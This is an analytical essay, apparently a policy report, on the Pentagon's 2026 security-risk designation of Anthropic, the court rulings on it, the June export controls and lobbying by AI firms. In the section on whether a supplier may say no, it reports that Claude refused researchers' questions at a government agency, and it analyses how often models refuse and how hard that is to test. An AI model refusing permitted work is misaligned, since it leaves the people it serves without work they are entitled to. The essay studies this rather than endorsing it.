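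Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as § 3252, so the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. Whether she is right depends largely on the words "otherwise manipulate". Judges often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it, and "manipulate" after "sabotage" suggests something hostile. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a firm can do another, extracting data, without malice. Congress also wrote "person" in FASCSA where § 3252 has "adversary".

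The majority's reading is reasonable, but it gives officials very wide power because almost every software supplier can alter its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a supply-chain risk would include a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer that has not paid. SpaceX controls where Starlink works and reportedly raised its price during the Iran war, so it has far more power over a current operation than Anthropic had.

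The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the wording of the two laws does not explain that disagreement. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, so both courts had to decide whether Anthropic's public criticism had caused the designation. Lin found that it had, citing Michael's complaints about the press and Hegseth's about "corporate virtue-signaling". The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

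The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is the meeting of 24 February. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract and did not ask Amodei to stop criticising him, so a company that had signed would probably have escaped however much it complained. But Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and nobody mentioned a designation until the quarrel was in the newspapers. Anthropic probably lost its military work because of its refusal, but the ban probably reached a housing regulator because the quarrel had become public.

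The courts also differed over whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before being labelled a security risk. Lin held that the government must normally warn a domestic company and let it reply first, and that a hearing would have exposed the mistakes about how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon gave its reasons promptly and let Anthropic contest them afterwards, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

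Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reported in Law360. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and a California court had ruled the other way.

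### Taking Claude out

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The military therefore planned to keep using, for up to six months and during a war, a product that Michael had called an unacceptable threat. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court. Officials could fairly reply that removing software in the middle of a war is also dangerous.

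Replacing Claude is easy for an employee who uses it to draft letters, but harder for a contractor that has built a product around it. Trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government and had no clear guidance on products that Claude had helped to make. Some contractors switched quickly, including an Anthropic partner that moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

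The government also wanted Anthropic's next model. In April the company gave selected partners access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 17 April White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on the model. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, began using it at around the same time. The D.C. Circuit considered the government's continuing work with Anthropic too limited to undermine the government's case. Still, officials who truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to have given Mythos to the NSA, which protects military networks.

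The FASCSA designation allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude. But by mid-October it had not posted the formal exclusion order that Steptoe says the Pentagon needs to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe also thinks the Pentagon may have gone beyond the law by suggesting that contractors cannot use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract.

### The June export controls

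On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 for a small group that defends computer networks and Fable 5 for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department required it to deny both to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned, according to Harris and Cho.

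There is no public evidence that the quarrel with the Pentagon caused the controls, though they could look like more punishment. Officials had a security reason, which Anthropic had largely supplied itself by limiting the first Mythos model to about 50 partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic considered Fable 5, a model of the same class, safe for general use, and the government may have wanted to check. The 18 days make it hard to say whether officials were careful or had overreacted and then changed their minds.

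Whatever the motive, the state could cost Anthropic more as a regulator than as a customer. The most the Pentagon had ever agreed to pay it was $200 million. In May Anthropic put its revenue at $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over the 18 days of the controls. If customers accounting for a tenth of that had stopped paying because they lost the two models, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million. Many customers probably used older Claude models instead, so the real loss may have been much smaller.

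### Who sets the rules of war

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an officer might need to know which firm's model each system used before giving an order, and soldiers would be bound by terms they had never negotiated. Some of Anthropic's limits did apply to the military in this way, through the usage terms that firms such as Palantir accepted.

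Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If true, this is the best support for the Pentagon's complaint. The call would have been a way to relax the limit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. But an officer facing incoming missiles should not have to wait for a company to grant an exception.

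In February 2026 the Pentagon had no AI model other than Anthropic's on its classified systems. Anthropic's defenders can argue that the government kept its power to decide because contract terms bind only a buyer who accepts them, but that argument holds only if the buyer has an alternative.

They can also object that the surveillance of Americans has little to do with the rules of war, and that Congress is part of the elected government too. As Senator Warren pointed out, no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" leaves that choice to the Pentagon. Officials would answer that Congress can pass a law and that, until it does, the decision belongs to the president. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants suppliers to fill gaps in legislation, but a weaker one to a firm that does not want its own product used in a certain way.

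Usage terms have serious weaknesses as a way of making policy. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use, so its terms relied on the customer's good faith. Microsoft enforced its terms against an Israeli intelligence unit only after a newspaper found the breach. A firm can also drop its rules at any time without outside approval, as OpenAI and Google did with their bans on military work. Amodei seems to have recognised these weaknesses, since he was also arguing in public for limits that would bind everyone.

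### Whether a supplier may say no

Anthropic holds that a firm may decline to sell on certain terms without being punished for it. Few people dispute this in ordinary markets, and the government did not punish Google when it left Project Maven in 2018. No one disputes the Pentagon's right to stop buying, either. As an article in Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The disagreement is over what else the government may do.

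One objection is that Google left, while Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its conditions, which officials could see as a bid for a say in military decisions. But a supplier leaves the decision with the customer when it asks for a condition and offers to help with the handover if the customer refuses.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a more serious concern, that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe, the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. In the milder account in the California record, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about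 the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Refusals come from a model's training, not from usage terms. Claude might refuse a request even if Anthropic had signed everything the Pentagon wanted, and so might a model from a firm that did sign. Testing reduces the risk of unexpected refusals but does not remove it. If a model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, testers who try 500 have a 61% chance of seeing no refusal (0.999 to the power of 500). With 5,000 tries the chance falls below 1%, but nobody can test a situation that nobody has foreseen. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

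She was right, but the same is true of every supplier's model. The Pentagon evidently worried about refusals from other models too, since it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". The concern justifies singling out Anthropic only if a company with strong views about military AI is more likely to train a model that refuses. That is plausible, and a buyer may reasonably act on a suspicion when choosing between products. But the government offered no evidence that this had happened with the version of Claude made for national security work.

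If the Pentagon only stopped buying from Anthropic, it could still receive Claude in a subcontractor's product. A buyer is entitled to tell every supplier in the chain that it does not want a component. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already let the government keep barred firms out of most subcontracts, under procedures that give the firm more protection. Using those rules would have been slower, but it could have given the Pentagon nearly all the security it claimed to want without calling an American company an adversary.

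Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, asked the full D.C. Circuit on 20 October to reconsider, MeriTalk reported. They had served under presidents of both parties, though the best-known worked for Democrats. They argued that Hegseth had announced the result first and found reasons later, which they called a typical sign of pretext. They also warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

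The point about the order of events is persuasive. Officials had debated Anthropic's terms for months before the announcement, but those debates were about a contract, and nobody had assessed the company as a security threat. The warning about safeguards may go too far, because OpenAI announced limits much like Anthropic's when it made its own deal and was not penalised. Officials seem to have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's refusal to also accept "all lawful purposes". Other firms may still conclude that it is safer not to argue with the Pentagon.

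Judges usually defer to officials on national security. Just Security suggests that courts would have strong reasons to accept a Pentagon decision that Claude was unfit for sensitive military work, because that judgement falls within the Pentagon's expertise, but that they should not defer to a penalty for public advocacy. On this view, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems, and require its contractors to leave it out of what they deliver, without giving reasons that would satisfy a sceptical judge. Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic and the order to civilian agencies went much further, and this reasoning does not support either.

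### One supplier, three or eight

How much Anthropic's terms could affect the Pentagon depended on its rivals. Suppose that n suppliers could do the job equally well, and that each has a probability p of insisting on a ban on autonomous weapons. If they decide independently, the Pentagon is stuck with the ban only when all of them insist, which has a probability of

pⁿ

If p is one half, the ban has a 50% chance of holding with one supplier, 12.5% with three and 0.4% with eight. The Pentagon's list in May had eight firms, but only three had leading models of their own, so three is the more realistic number.

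But firms do not decide independently. They hire from the same small group of engineers and read the same research, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If firms always took the same position, the chance that all of them would insist on restrictions would stay at 50%, however many there were. A customer who wants no restrictions therefore has a reason to stop suppliers from forming a common view, and one way to do that is to punish the first supplier that refuses. If the punishment cut each firm's chance of insisting from 50% to 20%, the chance that three independent firms would all insist would fall from 12.5% to 0.8%. Lin inferred from officials' words and timing that they had meant to make a public example of Anthropic.

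Rivals also need time to replace a supplier. Anthropic came closest to having a veto in the months when Claude had no substitute on classified systems, and Hegseth threatened to force the company to cooperate. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, a refusal could delay its plans but not block them. If it had had many good suppliers from the start, it would have had little reason to threaten anyone, because it could have switched to another within a week.

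Anthropic's terms appear to have had little effect on military conduct. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for either of the two purposes they prohibited. If it did not, the terms changed nothing before the dispute. Afterwards, officials made agreements with other firms. The terms may have had a larger effect on public debate, because a clause in a software licence led to a national argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

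The government influenced Anthropic's business more than Anthropic influenced the military's conduct, but it also fell short of its aim, because the company kept both exceptions. Melman described the Pentagon as the head office of its contractors, but a division of a company could not refuse its head office and carry on as Anthropic did. Anthropic could do so because it had revenue of $14 billion a year, nearly all of it from other customers. Its lawyers told Lin that the measures might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had written to it in alarm. Most of that risk came from the order to other companies, which Lin blocked within a month. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had more than tripled by the end of May, but the full ban was not in force for most of that time, so the growth does not show that the ban would have been harmless.

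## How AI firms shape policy on AI and national security

In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, President Joe Biden warned that an oligarchy was taking shape in America. He recalled Eisenhower's 1961 speech and spoke of the "potential rise of a tech-industrial complex", according to the Associated Press report carried by rdnewsNOW. In the same address, reproduced in Policy Magazine's *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025), he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Technology companies often make that argument when they ask the government for help or fewer rules.

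Eisenhower worried about arms makers and, separately, about scientific experts whose advice officials cannot easily check, and an AI firm can be both. Anthropic was a Pentagon supplier when the two fell into dispute. The government might also regulate Anthropic, because criminals or hostile states might misuse its models, and Anthropic is the government's main source of information on what those models can do.

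An AI firm's claim about its model's abilities can affect procurement, regulation and intelligence assessments at once. If a firm says its next model can break into almost any computer network, the Pentagon has a reason to buy it, a regulator has a reason to restrict it, and an intelligence analyst learns what China might have in a year. For Boeing, by contrast, the price of a tanker and the safety of an airliner are separate questions for separate officials. An AI firm has a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities if it wants to sell, and to play down the danger if it wants to avoid rules. These motives partly check each other if all the officials hear the same claim, but not if the firm can tell the Pentagon one thing in a classified briefing and legislators another in public.

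### What officials learn from the firms

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in early 2024 about how the industry influenced the US government. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei was then a fellow at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, funding academics in ten, and withholding or selecting information in nine. These are the impressions of a small group, gathered before the frontier AI firms had Pentagon contracts or large election funds, so they are most useful as a baseline.

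An order that Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Officials lost this source of information when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can run independent tests, but it works mostly by agreement with the firms, which decide whether and when to hand over unreleased models.

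The government also finds it hard to hire people who could judge the firms' claims. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel blames higher pay in the private sector. Borrowing staff from industry would bring in knowledge but also create a revolving door. As a result, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer.

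Firms also supply evidence about foreign threats. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company held the records, so outsiders could not fully check its account. Anthropic had some reason to be truthful, since the report showed that criminals or spies could misuse the company's product. But the report also supported Anthropic's case for stricter limits on China's access to AI.

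Public submissions are easier to study than briefings. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each one cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, with about four in a comment of typical length, compared with nearly ten for universities. Universities also cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that firms capture regulators through public comments alone.

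This is good evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical papers, which only one of Wei's interviewees had raised. But many of the businesses do not develop AI, and a firm may not need to cite much if it can show an official the results of a private test. The study also found that 75 of the 117 papers businesses cited from their own research had not yet passed peer review, so officials who relied on those 75 were relying largely on the firm's word.

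### The argument from China

Early in 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI described America's lead over China as narrow and asked for relief from hundreds of proposed state laws. Anthropic asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports and to test new models for security risks. Google said some export rules overburdened American cloud companies. All three appealed to American leadership in AI, and each asked for policies that suited its business.

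The plan, published in July 2025, included something for most of them. It directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. It also called for better enforcement of chip controls. But in January, before the submissions arrived, Trump had ordered officials to remove obstacles to American AI "dominance". The firms may have influenced the plan's details, but there is little sign that they set its direction.

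One of Wei's interviewees said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. The argument has some merit, because Chinese models are good and a very slow approval process could erase America's lead. How much of the lead a rule would use up depends on its details. If China is six months behind, a compulsory test that delays each American model by two weeks uses up about a thirteenth of the lead, while a ten-month review would use up all of it. The loss from a short test need not grow with each new model, since engineers can work on the next one while officials test the last.

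Rivalry with China can also support opposite policies. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, says that America should sell them to China, because otherwise Chinese firms will build a rival industry. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such sales in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia would earn money from the sales, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. Both may well believe what they say, but because the rivalry can support either policy, firms have more room to influence which one officials choose.

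### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise part-time on adopting technology. Unlike most people who move between industry and government, they kept their company posts.

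The practice has precedents. The Army commissions doctors and lawyers directly, and in 1942 it made William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up arms production. But Knudsen had left General Motors and worked for the government full-time.

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's first contract within days of Weil's commission, but it must have chosen the firm earlier, so the timing is no evidence of a favour. The Army said it would keep the four out of projects that could benefit their companies. Such a rule can stop an officer from helping his employer win a contract, but it does less to limit general advice. An officer who persuades the Army to spend more on AI and less on vehicles helps every AI supplier, including his employer. The public doesn't know what the four advised or whether anyone followed it.

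### Money in the 2026 elections

AI firms and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, backing groups that disagreed over regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

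Each sum is more than twice what the arms industry gave to campaigns in 2022, though the totals are not directly comparable because much of the AI money paid for independent advertising. Still, AI firms and their investors spend a lot on politics relative to the little the industry earns from the Pentagon, and they have more at stake in regulation than in military contracts.

The midterm results are weak evidence that the spending helped candidates win. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its rival, Public First, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher success rate largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

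The most expensive test was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First had spent $15 million to support him. It is impossible to tell from a single race whether the attack advertisements were unusually effective or voters preferred his opponent for other reasons.

A donor may not get the policy it wants even when its candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Support for the industry also became a liability. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters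 said AI would do society more harm than good.

The money may matter more in keeping Congress from passing laws. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Opponents of regulation might also benefit if a legislator saw what happened to Bores and decided to leave AI alone, though voting records wouldn't show it. But members of Congress now have good reason to fear their voters too.

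### Nvidia and the export rules

Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China is the clearest case of an AI company affecting foreign policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. Nvidia earned $17 billion from China, about 13% of its revenue, in the last full financial year before the government tightened the rules in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* (2025). By comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's Pentagon contracts are each capped at $200 million.

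In April 2025 the American government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that America would lose one of its largest markets because of the ban. By September American officials had agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

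Huang also wanted to sell better chips to China. In November, an AFP report in SpaceDaily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025) described him lobbying hard in Washington and Beijing, "so far without success". A month later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials judged each licence application separately instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sent to American customers.

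Huang's lobbying probably mattered, because the policy changed within weeks while the military danger from China hardly changed. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to win the reversal. But Trump had also met President Xi Jinping at the end of October and wanted to protect a trade truce. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to fear that the bans were speeding up the work of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Huang had been making that argument for months and may have persuaded them, or they may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

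The government also had its own financial interest. The 25% tariff would have raised up to $600 million if it had applied to all $2.4 billion of the older data-centre chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, since officials still refused to license its Blackwell chips, which were a generation newer. Most likely, Trump wanted some kind of deal with China, and Nvidia influenced its timing and which chips it covered.

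China's government then limited the deal's value by restricting H200 imports to help its own chipmakers. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. American officials had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including companies the Pentagon had linked to China's military, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

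Huang briefly left the debate when he resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers, whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Huang denied having given away company or national security secrets. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had not concluded that she was a spy. Trump backed Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

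On 16 November, the Commerce Department closed a gap in the export controls. Chinese firms could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must identify their users, and exporters need additional licences to ship chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The gap mattered to Nvidia, which earned $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China in the quarter to July.

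Huang may not have been holding the rule back. The House had already passed a bill to the same effect, and the scandal made officials look careless about China, so officials had other reasons to act. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the customer, Megaspeed, to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. If so, diplomacy explains the delay at least as well as lobbying does.

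Lutnick had agreed to answer senators' questions about how far Huang and other technology executives influenced policy, according to The Business Times' *Senator says US Commerce Secretary Lutnick will not testify on Nvidia*. He then withdrew, and the White House said on 1 December that he would testify at a later hearing. Drafts of the H200 decision from before and after officials met Huang would be better evidence of Huang's influence than Lutnick's testimony.

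### Whether AI firms have captured policy

In 2024, most of Wei's interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that the government would regulate too weakly or not at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the effect Stigler had emphasised. One doubted that this made sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Compliance costs of $10 million would add only 1% to a new competitor's spending.

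*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because firms might capture it. It also observes that large technology firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage than asked for new ones to shut out rivals. If firms do capture AI regulation, the result is therefore more likely to be weak rules than rules that keep competitors out.

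Later critics are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 27 ways in which firms can capture AI regulation, find 249 instances in 100 news articles, and call the problem an emergency. Their count shows which tactics journalists report, and they say it does not measure how much capture has occurred. One of their largest categories covers firms that break or stretch existing laws, such as those on privacy, but a company can do so without influencing the officials who write or enforce them.

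Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry had deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. That interest is hard to define, since Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm was by far the most popular, so it is the fairest one to use here.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It was still a small step towards preventing harm, because there was no general federal law on AI safety for it to weaken. Nor is it evidence that the industry captured policy, because it did not replace a binding law that the government would otherwise have adopted. Trump had ruled out such a law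 two weeks earlier, when he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a less demanding law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

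The case has two weaknesses. Newsom had his own reasons for opposing SB 1047, including that it regulated models by size rather than by how people used them, and several members of Congress from California also opposed it. It is also uncertain whether SB 1047 would have prevented more harm than SB 53, which made compulsory some duties that firms had previously chosen for themselves. One of Wei's interviewees had suggested that a company might selfishly support such a law to make its competitors pay for things it already does. That reason would apply to Anthropic, but a law can serve both a company and the public.

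The fight over state AI laws is the best single test of whether the industry has captured policy. OpenAI and many investors wanted Congress to override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry had captured Congress. In December, after heavy lobbying, Trump gave the firms part of what Congress had refused by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His AI adviser at the time was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. The order comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture, but Trump had been hostile to AI regulation since his campaign and might have signed it without any lobbying.

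If AI firms had captured policy, they would not need to ask for stricter rules and be refused. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The president wanted neither. A firm risks little by making such calls if it expects the president to reject them, and a single national law might also replace stricter state ones. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that many companies that supported regulation in public supported it much less in private. Even so, the leading firms were publicly asking for more regulation than the government would give them.

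The firms also disagreed with each other. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, Nvidia and Anthropic wanted opposite rules on chips, and rival donors took opposite sides on Bores. Arms makers compete too, but they can all support a larger military budget, whereas AI firms have no obvious shared goal on safety. They do mostly agree that the country needs more data centres and electricity, so if the industry has captured any part of policy, it is more likely to be policy in those areas than safety rules.

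### When warnings invite state control

AI firms have spent years saying that their products might become extremely dangerous. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that this worked against Anthropic, because if advanced AI is like a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. The institution also thinks the comparison was partly an attempt at regulatory capture, because it presented a few laboratories as the only responsible owners. The government accepted that the technology was dangerous but rejected the idea that the laboratories should be in charge of it.

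The nuclear comparison is only a partly convincing explanation for the supply-chain designation. OpenAI had given similar warnings about powerful AI, but it accepted the Pentagon's terms and got a contract. The comparison may have made the government's position easier to defend, but officials would probably have resented any important supplier that set conditions.

The argument fits the export controls of June 2026 better, because Anthropic's caution about Mythos had given officials a security reason to impose them. A firm that wants to avoid state control therefore has a reason to keep quiet about what its models can do, which is a serious problem when officials depend on the firm for that information.

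The nuclear comparison could support either a state takeover of the most powerful AI models or just a licensing system for them. In the United States the government owns the warheads, but private companies run power reactors under public licences. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is closer to licensing. In 2026 the government instead refused general rules and used its security powers against one company at a time. Under a licence, a firm would at least know before a release what it had to do, whereas the June controls came afterwards.
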